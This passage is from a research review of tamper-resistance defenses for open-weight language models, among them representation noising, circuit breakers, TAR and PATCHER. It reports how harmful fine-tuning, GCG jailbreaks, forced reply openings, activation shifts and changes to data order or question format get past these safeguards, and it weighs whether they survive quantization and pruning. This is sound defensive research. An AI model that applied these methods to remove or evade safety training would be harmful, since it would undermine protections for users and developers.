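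Freezing only the last layer gave 0.67, which doesn't fit the other results, because the last layer should be among layers 20–31. The method is unstable from one training run to the next, so this result may be due to chance, as may the others that come from single runs. The evidence is strongest for the importance of the early layers, because freezing them removed the protection in all three attacks that the team tried.

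### Resistance in the original tests

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples and scored the model's answers to new questions. Selected scores show how the methods compare.

| Defense | Before the attack | 1,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
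| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 10) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Raising the harmful loss only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Representation noising | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Vaccine slowed the weakest attack but had no effect on the stronger ones. Representation noising resisted all of these attacks. It also kept the model useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 46% to 45%, and the model learned harmless tasks, such as turning a description of a video game into structured data, as well as before.

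Both added terms were necessary. Without the noise term, the score after the strongest attack was 0.71. Without the term that raises the harmful loss, it was 0.74, and even the weakest attack produced a score of 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

In these runs, the defense was trained on the same examples that the attacker used. This overlap mattered little within BeaverTails. When Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm out of the defense's training data and attacked with those, no score exceeded 0.14.

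They repeated the main test on Llama-2-13b-chat and on four Qwen 1.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and no model scored above 0.12 after an attack. Many of the lowest scores came from models whose writing had become incoherent during the attack. When asked about stealing corn from the roadside, one attacked Qwen model gave a confused answer about corn being illegal. As in the Vaccine tests, a low score doesn't always mean the model refused.

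### Where the resistance fails

Stronger fine-tuning still breaks the defense. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples, the score reached 0.74. Two passes through the same data also broke the defense at learning rates of 8×10⁻⁵ and above.

A much weaker attack succeeded when its data came from a different source than the defense's. Rosati and colleagues attacked with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used for testing, and the harmfulness score rose to 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions gave 0.06. Adding the other 230 HEx-PHI examples to the defense's training data lowered the score to 0.01, so a developer can close such a gap, but has to find it first.

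Fine-tuning on harmless data also increased harmfulness. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the defended model's average harmfulness on GPT-4's five-point scale rose from 1.16 to 2.13, while the undefended model's rose from 1.02 to 1.68. The paper reports this as a successful defense, even though the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one.

The training recipe is also delicate. Doubling the defense's learning rate, or running it for two epochs instead of one, raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to above 0.7. Even the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, made a large difference. With seed 42 the score was 0.11, and with seeds 7 and 17 it was 0.75 and 0.77. (Elsewhere the paper reports that the defense with seed 17 held up well.)

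Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead changed only the random order of the attack data, keeping the released model and the original code, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. An attacker who has the weights can try again, so the worst run matters more than the average.

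There is also some doubt about whether the method removes information at all. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell harmful from harmless text using each layer's representations. With a noise weight of 4, the probes were significantly less accurate than on the original model. With the weight of 0.001 used in the main results, their accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which was not statistically significant. Yet the larger weight gave much poorer resistance, with a score of 0.65 after the strongest attack. A probe tests only whether a model represents text as harmful, not whether the model can write such text. Still, the setting that removed more of this information resisted worse, which fits poorly with the paper's explanation.

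### Safety at inference time, and what it says about compression

Rosati and colleagues tested jailbreaks at inference time, when the model is in ordinary use and nobody changes its weights. They used 64 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The strongest jailbreak was GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the request. GCG succeeded on 11% of requests with the original Llama-2-7b-Chat and on 5% after representation noising, but with so few requests the difference is not statistically significant. Three other kinds of prompt never succeeded on either model.

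A second test used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous. Compliance with unsafe prompts fell from 8.1% to 4.6%, again not significantly. Full compliance with the harmless ones fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model more often mixed an answer with a refusal. The paper's overall conclusion is that representation noising neither improves nor harms safety at inference time, which is fair for harmful requests but rather generous given the drop in full compliance with harmless ones.

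These experiments varied the prompts but kept the weights fixed, whereas compression changes the weights. The experiments show that, before compression, the defended model gives harmful answers about as rarely as the original. They don't show how far rounding or pruning could move the weights before refusals began to fail.

After quantization, a model defended with representation noising might lose its refusals at the same rate as the original, since the defense adds little to the refusals themselves. Or it might stay safer, because even if rounding weakened a refusal, the model should be less likely to produce the harmful answer. Rosati and colleagues found that the defended model gave harmful answers much lower probabilities than the original did, which slightly favors the second possibility. Jailbreaks could have provided better evidence, since they also get past refusals and show how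 the model then responds, but the original model already resisted nearly all of them. The paper doesn't include an experiment on a quantized model, which would settle the question.

### How circuit breakers reroute a harmful reply

Zou and colleagues call their main technique representation rerouting. It compares the original model, whose weights stay frozen, with a copy that is being trained. Both process the same text, and the loss depends on how their representations differ.

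The first of two datasets, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful replies written by a model without safety training. A model that refuses well might never enter a harmful state when it reads a harmful request, so for such models Zou and colleagues remove the request and keep only the reply. On this set, training minimizes the rerouting loss:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(r_orig, r_new)), where cos(r_orig, r_new) = r_orig · r_new / (‖r_orig‖ ‖r_new‖)

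The cosine is 1 when the new representation points the same way as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. If the original is (3, 4), a new representation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, so the loss is high. At (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. At (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the original, the cosine is −1, but the cutoff keeps the loss at 0. Pushing a representation beyond a right angle therefore doesn't reduce the loss any further.

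The second dataset, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that look dangerous. For Llama-3, which already refuses well, it also contains refusals. Here the copy should behave like the original, so the retain loss is the distance between the two representations:

L_retain = ‖r_orig − r_new‖₂

At step t of T, the program combines the losses with changing weights:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

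With α = 10, the setting for Llama-3, rerouting starts with a weight of 10 and retention with 0. By the end of training, both have a weight of 5.

Representation noising trains harmful states toward Gaussian noise, while rerouting only trains them away from their original direction. Zou and colleagues also tried random targets. On Llama-3, training toward one constant random vector failed to converge. Using a new random vector with positive entries at each step worked, but the average attack success rate was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss over the same six attacks.

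Training changes only low-rank adapters, the small added matrices also used in the Booster experiments. Zou and colleagues put them on every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20 and computed the losses at layers 10 and 20. Training ran for 150 steps of 16 examples each and took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor.

The effect is easiest to see when an attacker forces the opening of a reply. Zou and colleagues started Llama-3's answer with the first words of instructions for making an illegal drug. From layer 10 onward, the representations diverged sharply from the original model's while the model was still reading those words. In a test on Mistral-7B, a disguised spelling of the drug's name delayed the change until the model had begun to write. In such cases, the reply typically starts out harmful but becomes meaningless before it reveals anything useful.

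A reply like that counts as a failed attack, but it isn't a refusal. A circuit-breaker model therefore relies on both the refusals from its earlier safety training and the disruption that takes over when they fail. A compression test that measured only the attack success rate could miss a loss of refusals as long as the disruption still worked.

### Results against jailbreaks

The original evaluation tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 on HarmBench. A language model judged the outputs, with manual checks. Some of the attack success rates, in percent, are listed below.

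| Attack | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Forced opening of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Shifted activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

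General ability hardly changed. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral. Refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

The attack that shifts activations is the most similar to compression, because rounding error also moves activations. It adds a chosen vector to the outputs of ten layers to push the model away from refusing. The low success rates show that circuit breakers can tolerate at least one deliberate disturbance of this kind. But quantization or pruning would also change the model's weights, including the adapters that disrupt harmful internal states, which this attack leaves untouched.

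### Later tests with fine-tuning

Zou and colleagues did not fine-tune their defended models on harmful data. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) later did so with the released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of eight safety-tuned models they tested for refusal. Their harmful fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples and 2 to 16 gradient steps. All eight models were vulnerable to attacks that change weights or activations, and fine-tuning tended to work better than jailbreak prompts.

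Che and colleagues also adapted both defenses to unlearning, using new versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. They tested these models with multiple-choice questions on which guessing gets about 25% of answers right.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after the most effective tampering attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 65% |
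| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% |

Rerouting was the best of eight methods at removing this knowledge while keeping the model useful, but tampering still brought most of the knowledge back. A few steps of fine-tuning alone recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that left the model usable. These figures measure removed knowledge, so they don't show how often the released circuit-breaker model would refuse after the same treatment. But they are evidence against the idea that disrupting a representation erases what the model knows, since so little training could hardly have taught it the biology from scratch.

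### The location and size of the weight changes

Representation noising trains the whole model, and its effect depends on changes in the early and middle layers. Rosati and colleagues plotted the distance between weights at each layer and found a more even spread than with the simpler defense. However, they describe these as distances from a harmfully fine-tuned model, not from the original weights, so the plot doesn't directly show how far the defense moved each layer.

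For circuit breakers, the location is clear. The adapters cover layers 0–20 of a 32-layer model, and the remaining layers keep their original weights. Zou and colleagues report neither the adapters' rank, which limits how complex a change they can make, nor the size of the change. Che and colleagues used rank 16 in their unlearning version. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, with 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% of the 16.8 million weights in the full matrix. Merging it into the model gives

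W′ = W + BA

The product BA is the same size as W, so merging usually changes almost every weight in W, though perhaps most of them only slightly. Quantizing the merged matrix W′ then rounds the original weights and the defense together, and a change much smaller than the rounding step may be lost. If the adapters stay separate at 16 bits, rounding affects only W, but the adapters then have to work with activations from a quantized model, which they weren't trained on. Che and colleagues attacked the released circuit-breaker model in several ways, including pruning 15% of its weights with Wanda, but they did not test quantization.

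## Tamper-resistant training: rehearsing the attack before release

Booster simulates one step of an attack at each step of its training, while Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates 64. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR as a defense for models whose weights anyone can download, and assumes an attacker who can run 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Most of the paper's experiments concern removed knowledge, and a smaller set concerns refusal. None involves quantization or pruning.

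### An attack inside every training step

TAR adapts meta-learning, which trains a model's starting weights with a view to how later training from them will go. The usual aim is a starting point from which a few steps are enough to learn a new task. TAR looks for one from which an attacker's training goes badly. It begins with a model that already has some safeguard, which doesn't need to resist fine-tuning, and then solves

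minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack starting from θ, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked copy still fails at the harmful task. The retain loss L_retain, which protects ordinary ability, is the usual prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those it had before this stage of training. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

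One training step has an inner loop and an outer loop:

1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, it computes L_TR and its gradient on a batch of examples that the simulated attacker doesn't train on.
3. In the outer loop, it discards the copy, combines these gradients with the gradient of the retain loss, and updates the original weights.

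Measuring at several points gives attacks of many lengths for the price of one.

Computing the exact gradient requires tracing how a small change in the original weights alters all 64 attack steps, which takes too much compute for a large model. TAR instead treats attack(θ) as θ + Δ with Δ fixed, so the gradient computed at the attacked weights can be applied directly to the original ones. This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator. For example, if a model has one weight, w = 2, and the attacker uses the loss w² and a learning rate of 0.1, one attack step moves the weight to 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. If L_TR is (w − 3)², its slope at 1.6 is −2.8. But the attacked weight is always 0.8 times the original, so the exact slope with respect to the original weight is 0.8 × (−2.8) = −2.24. TAR would use −2.8, which has the right sign but is too large in magnitude. In a real model the omitted factor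 is a matrix, so the gradient's direction can also be wrong.

### Separate losses for knowledge and refusal

For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy as L_TR after trying the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. With the reversed loss, the attacker's loss exploded in the first few simulated steps but stayed low in later ones, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, and its entropy is highest, at ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76, when all are equally likely. Training pushes the attacked copy toward this maximum on hazardous text, so that it can only guess the next token. The aim is to keep the harmful loss flat at a high level, whereas Booster left it flat at a low one.

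For refusal, L_TR comes from direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse replies:

L_TR = −log σ( β · [ log(p(refusal)/p₀(refusal)) − log(p(harmful)/p₀(harmful)) ] )

Here p is the attacked copy's probability for a reply, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The inner loop trains the copy on harmful replies, and the outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the copy favors the refusal even after that training. Tamirisa and colleagues note that this loss doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss.

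The range of rehearsed attacks was fairly narrow. Training for each knowledge domain used six attacks, which combined three choices of data with two learning rates. Some trained on harmless text before the hazardous text, and in chemistry and cybersecurity others trained on harmless text alone. Training for refusal used three attacks, which differed only in learning rate. Every attack, for knowledge or refusal, ran for 64 steps with the same optimizer and updated every weight. Training took 750 outer steps for knowledge (about 48,000 simulated attack steps) but only 100 for refusal (about 6,400).

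### Original results for removed knowledge

The knowledge experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions measure expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Before the rehearsal stage, the team trained the model to map hazardous text to random vectors, much as representation noising does. After that stage, they ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other two domains, with 500 steps per attack and three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with an earlier unlearning method, RMU, for comparison. Random guessing would score 25%.

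| Domain | No defense | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defense | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Under these attacks, TAR kept the knowledge hidden far better than RMU did, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In biology, reducing the weight on the tamper-resistance loss (λ_TR) from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised accuracy on the hidden knowledge after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. The paper's introduction mentions resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the attacks in the final version's tables all stop at 500.

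The rehearsal stage accounts for most of the resistance. With the random mapping alone, biology accuracy rose from 27.3% before the attacks to 61.6% after them. With the rehearsal alone, it fell on average from 47.3% to 35.5%, even though the attacks were meant to restore it. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that where hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general ability was low as well. Part of the protection therefore seems to come from the attack damaging the model, which leaves the attacker with something of little use. The same could happen to an honest user whose data included text from the restricted field. Fine-tuning on economics worked normally, raising accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and on hazardous biology only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

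### Original results for refusal

The refusal results are much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five variants of a fine-tuning attack on five models, each with ten passes over 541 harmful conversations from a dataset that TAR's training had not used. They then tested the models with jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. The MT-Bench scores are from before the attacks.

| Model | MT-Bench | Attack success before fine-tuning (%) | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) |
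|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Same model with circuit breakers | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| Same model with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-2-7B with representation noising | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
| Zephyr-7B trained against jailbreaks (R2D2) | 6.0 | 25.0 | 78.3 |

Jailbreaks succeeded least often against TAR after fine-tuning, but nearly two thirds still worked. TAR also more than doubled the jailbreak success rate before the model was fine-tuned, and lowered its conversation score by 1.8 points. Tamirisa and colleagues say that safety before the attack was not their priority. But someone who downloads a model and only compresses it starts with the model in that state, which TAR made less safe in this test.

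Circuit breakers scored best before fine-tuning and worst after it, which is the clearest sign so far that a defense can strongly resist jailbreaks but have almost no resistance to fine-tuning.

By the end of TAR's refusal training, the copies attacked in rehearsal favored the refusal over the harmful reply in nearly every pair. The gap between that result and 63.9% suggests that success in rehearsal carried over poorly to real attacks. The real attacks used other data and ran for roughly 170 steps or more, the test prompts were jailbreaks, and favoring a written refusal over a written harmful reply is easier than generating a refusal. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

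### The re-examination by Qi and colleagues

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues tested the released TAR and representation noising models using only the kinds of attack that each paper had claimed to resist. They chose the biology version of TAR because the original paper had reported only a marginal benefit for refusal. Their conclusions about TAR therefore apply to removed knowledge, and those about representation noising to harmful answers.

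Several small details changed the outcome:

- **The order of the data.** Qi and colleagues repeated three of TAR's own attacks, each five times with the training data in a different random order. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had failed and the other had recovered about 45% accuracy. In the repeats, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model.
- **The training software.** With a widely used public trainer in place of the original code, attacks on both defenses succeeded more consistently. The model with representation noising became as harmful as an undefended one.
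- **The fine-tuning settings.** A modest change to the learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR reliable. Training small added matrices instead of all the weights also largely defeated it, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported. Only two of their attacks were of that kind, so the average hid the failure.
- **The format of the question.** The first released TAR model scored near chance on the standard test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and read the answers from its full replies, accuracy rose above 45%. Some of the knowledge had been accessible without any fine-tuning.

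The team also asked whether either defense removes information. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was meant to preserve brought back much of the hazardous biology knowledge, and fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the harmful answering that representation noising had suppressed. Data with no harmful content can hardly teach a model harmful information, so the information was probably still in the model.

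TAR's resistance seems to have depended on training being unstable during the attacks. Qi and colleagues saw very large gradients and a spike in the loss during the first few steps of the original attacks, and they suspect the resulting updates were so big that they broke the model. When training started smoothly, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell toward zero. This fits the sign in the original experiments that attacks were damaging TAR models.

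The second released model, trained on cleaner data, no longer revealed its knowledge when the question format changed. It had other problems, as the scores below (in percent) show.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Second TAR biology model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 18.8 |
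| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 32.2 |

The model often produced nonsense, including in reply to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" The multiple-choice tests in the original paper had shown only part of this damage. The last two rows show that training a model to lose dangerous knowledge also weakened its refusals in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training partly overwrote those refusals, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

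Tamirisa and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper, from February 2025. They traced the problem with question formats to hazardous biology accidentally included in the retain data, and retrained the models without it. They also confirmed that results after 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. Their shuffling library had overridden their chosen seeds, so the original test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in the rehearsals. After fixing this, they found that protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that, and they reran their main tests at 500. They still regard this as a large improvement over earlier methods, since the rehearsals lasted only 64 steps. That is a fair reading of their averages, but it is a narrower claim than resistance to thousands of steps, and attacks that train small added matrices still succeed.

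### What a rehearsal can cover

TAR's protection held against several optimizers that the rehearsals never used, and it lasted longer when Tamirisa and colleagues raised the number of simulated steps in each rehearsal from 8 to 64. But one type of attack, which alternated between training on harmless and hazardous data, recovered 58.7% accuracy in biology. After the team added a version of this attack to the rehearsals, accuracy fell to 29.7%.

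A later method lengthens the rehearsal. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which runs a long simulated attack, records the total weight change δ, and reuses it for many defense steps:

minimize over θ: α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe replies, so the model learns to give them both with and without the attack's weight change. TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, which soon becomes too expensive as attacks get longer. The case for longer rehearsals rests on a bound for the relative error of the training gradient, which for small learning rates η is approximately

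error ≤ η · [ M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) ]

T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and the rehearsed attack. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the ratio of their sizes. Making the two attacks the same length removes the second term but not the first. The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the rehearsal.

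After full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful BeaverTails data, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a test of refusal, was 18.2% with PATCHER, 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 91.2% with TAR. TAR did worse than ordinary training in all nine combinations of attack data and test. A competitor ran these tests on a much smaller model than TAR was built for, but they add to the doubts about whether TAR protects refusals. PATCHER's rate reached 71.4% with a different attack dataset, so longer rehearsals haven't solved the problem of unfamiliar data.

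*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen methods and groups TAR with the "look-ahead" defenses. These defenses simulate attacks that include single gradient steps, longer fine-tuning runs and learned low-rank patches, but none simulates rounding or pruning. The paper also tests six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster but not TAR, by continuing harmful fine-tuning for three epochs on four models. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to the defenses being designed against a limited attacker, with nothing to enforce the protection beyond those limits.

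TAR and PATCHER simulate only changes that are sums of optimizer steps. A longer fine-tuning attack is also such a sum, but the changes from rounding and pruning need not resemble one. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on the TAR paper, Mazeika (2024) defined tampering as any edit to the weights that attacks a safeguard, with fine-tuning as one example. TAR's training covers only that example, and the TAR paper lists other forms of tampering as future work. Che and colleagues later included pruning in tests of tamper resistance. There is also evidence that other defenses against fine-tuning fail under different kinds of attack. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, attacks that compute no gradients raised success rates on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Those attacks are deliberate, unlike compression, so the figures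 don't predict what rounding would do.

A developer could add compression to TAR's objective. The function attack(θ) could return a quantized or pruned copy of the model, which would take less compute than 64 steps of fine-tuning. The straight-through estimator would still apply, since training with quantization commonly uses it to pass gradients through the rounding step. PATCHER's δ could likewise be a rounding error, Q(θ) − θ, but neither paper tries training against compression.

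## Why resisting gradient steps differs from tolerating rounding and pruning

Vaccine, Booster and TAR prepare a model for weight changes directed against refusal. Rounding and pruning follow rules that don't depend on refusal, so they should usually do less harm than directed changes of the same size. A defense would help against both kinds of change if it made refusal insensitive to every small change in the weights. How likely that is depends on the shape of the loss around the released weights.

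### The worst change and the average change

Let L be the loss on refusals, which is low when the model makes them likely. For a small change Δ to the weights w,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, or slope, at the released weights, and the matrix H describes the curvature, or how fast the slope changes in each direction. If training has fully converged on this loss, g is zero and only the curvature term remains.

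An attacker who can choose any change of length ρ should then move in the direction with the greatest curvature, λ_max. A random change of the same length spreads over all n directions, so on average it meets the average curvature, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The increases in loss are

worst case: ½ ρ² λ_max

average: ½ ρ² (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n) / n

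A model with 1,000 weights might have a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other 999. If ρ is 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. The average curvature is (100 + 99.9) / 1,000, or about 0.2, so a random change raises the loss by about 0.001. The worst change raises the loss about 500 times as much because it lies entirely along the one sharp direction, while a random change lies mostly along the others.

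In this example, the sharp direction accounts for half of the total curvature, and real models may be similar. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, estimated curvature from the gradients of the loss on refusals, one block of weights at a time. On average, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature in the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for the loss on answers to science questions.

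### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested random changes to the weights of four chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. They drew a random direction, scaled it to the norm of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and moved the model along it by up to half that norm. At each point they measured the attack success rate on 80 AdvBench requests, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The models refused as reliably as before when their weights stayed close to the released ones, but refusal collapsed abruptly beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin and found wider basins in larger models.

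Harmful fine-tuning moved Llama-2 out of the basin. Its attack success rate across all 520 AdvBench requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2% after training on ten harmful examples, and to 95.4% after a hundred. After training on a hundred harmful examples mixed with a hundred safe ones, the model stayed inside the basin and kept refusing.

The basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved models' weights equal distances in different directions. They again found a basin along random directions. Along the worst direction, which they identified by gradient search, models lost every tested ability at the shortest distance tried. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data for ten steps produced a direction between these extremes. Along it, the model quickly lost its refusals but kept its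 abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

If rounding error behaved like a random change, then, refusal should usually survive it, depending on the size of the error. Kaya measured 4-bit rounding error at about 9% of the weights' norm in two models with three billion weights. Pruning can make a larger change. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, setting the smallest half to zero changes the matrix by about 27% of its norm, and any other choice of half changes it more. Random changes of roughly this size can be harmful. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) gave a model a random change as large as the one made by its post-training, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60% to 5%. That result concerns ability, so it doesn't show how large a change would make refusal fail.

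### The case for transfer

A fine-tuning defense would transfer best to compression if it flattened the loss on refusals in every direction. The worst-case formula would then bound the damage from any weight change of length ρ, whether it came from an attacker's fine-tuning, quantization or pruning.

However, a defense need not reduce the worst-case and average increases equally. If it lowers the sharp curvature in the example from 100 to 1 and leaves the other 999 unchanged, the worst-case increase falls a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 0.005, but the average only halves, from 0.0010 to 0.0005. If the same training also doubled the other 999 curvatures to 0.2, the average would return to 0.0010. A model could therefore become far more resistant to attack without tolerating random changes any better.

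Some theory links the two kinds of robustness in the other direction, from random noise to fine-tuning. Suppose a model refuses a share p of harmful requests, on average, when someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Chen, Wei and colleagues apply a known theorem to show that after any fine-tuning that moves the weights a distance d, the share under the same noise is at least

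Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for harmful fine-tuning too, but it is very loose. For Qwen2.5-7B, the team established a p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With those values, the guarantee falls to 50% once fine-tuning has moved the weights by 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250, because it touches some seven billion weights. Even a light round of preference training on a model with half a billion weights moved them by 1.37 in Altaf's measurements, far beyond the distance at which the guarantee becomes useless.

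Chen, Wei and colleagues pre-trained a small GPT-2 model with random noise on its weights, and it lost less of its ability when they later fine-tuned it on Alpaca. This shows that noise tolerance can bring some resistance to ordinary fine-tuning, at least for general ability. For Vaccine, Booster and TAR to keep refusals intact after compression, resistance to harmful fine-tuning would have to bring noise tolerance, and that tolerance would have to cover refusals.

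### The case against

A flat loss at the released weights doesn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the sharpest curvature of the refusal loss by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of their safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B models from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Part of the flattening may reflect the model's confidence, since the gradients used to measure sharpness shrink as the model becomes nearly certain of its refusals. Sharpness also rose again during fine-tuning, about elevenfold in one part of the last layer.

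They then tried a flatness-seeking optimizer during the harmless fine-tuning, whereas the defenses in question act earlier. For a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the attack success rate after 100 examples from 72.4% to 18.7%, and the rate after 5,000 examples from 69.4% to 52.1%.

Fine-tuning can also turn toward sensitive directions as it proceeds. Springer and colleagues analyze a case in which the first gradient step barely moves the weights along these directions. If the fine-tuning loss is curved in the right way, later steps bend toward them, and the distance moved along them grows with the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. This result depends on conditions that may not hold in every model. One-off rounding cannot turn toward sensitive directions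 in this way because it changes the weights in a single step.

The defenses also protect different quantities, and not all of them simulate a disturbance. The table sets them beside the two kinds of compression.

| Method | What the disturbance changes | Direction | Size | What training protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Hidden states | Raises the loss on safe answers fastest | Fixed total length ρ | Low loss on safe answers |
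| Booster | Adapter weights | Lowers the loss on harmful answers fastest | One step of length 0.1 by default | Harmful loss that falls little in that step |
| Representation noising | No simulated disturbance | – | – | Noise-like states and high loss for harmful answers, low loss for safe ones |
| Circuit breakers | No simulated disturbance | – | – | Altered states for harmful replies, unchanged states for other text |
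| TAR, refusal version | All weights | Follows gradient steps on harmful answers | Result of 64 steps | Preference for refusals after the attack |
| 4-bit rounding | Nearly all weights | Depends on the weights and the grid | About 9% of the norm in Kaya's two models | – |
| Pruning half the weights | Selected weights | Toward zero | At least 27% of the norm for bell-curve weights | – |

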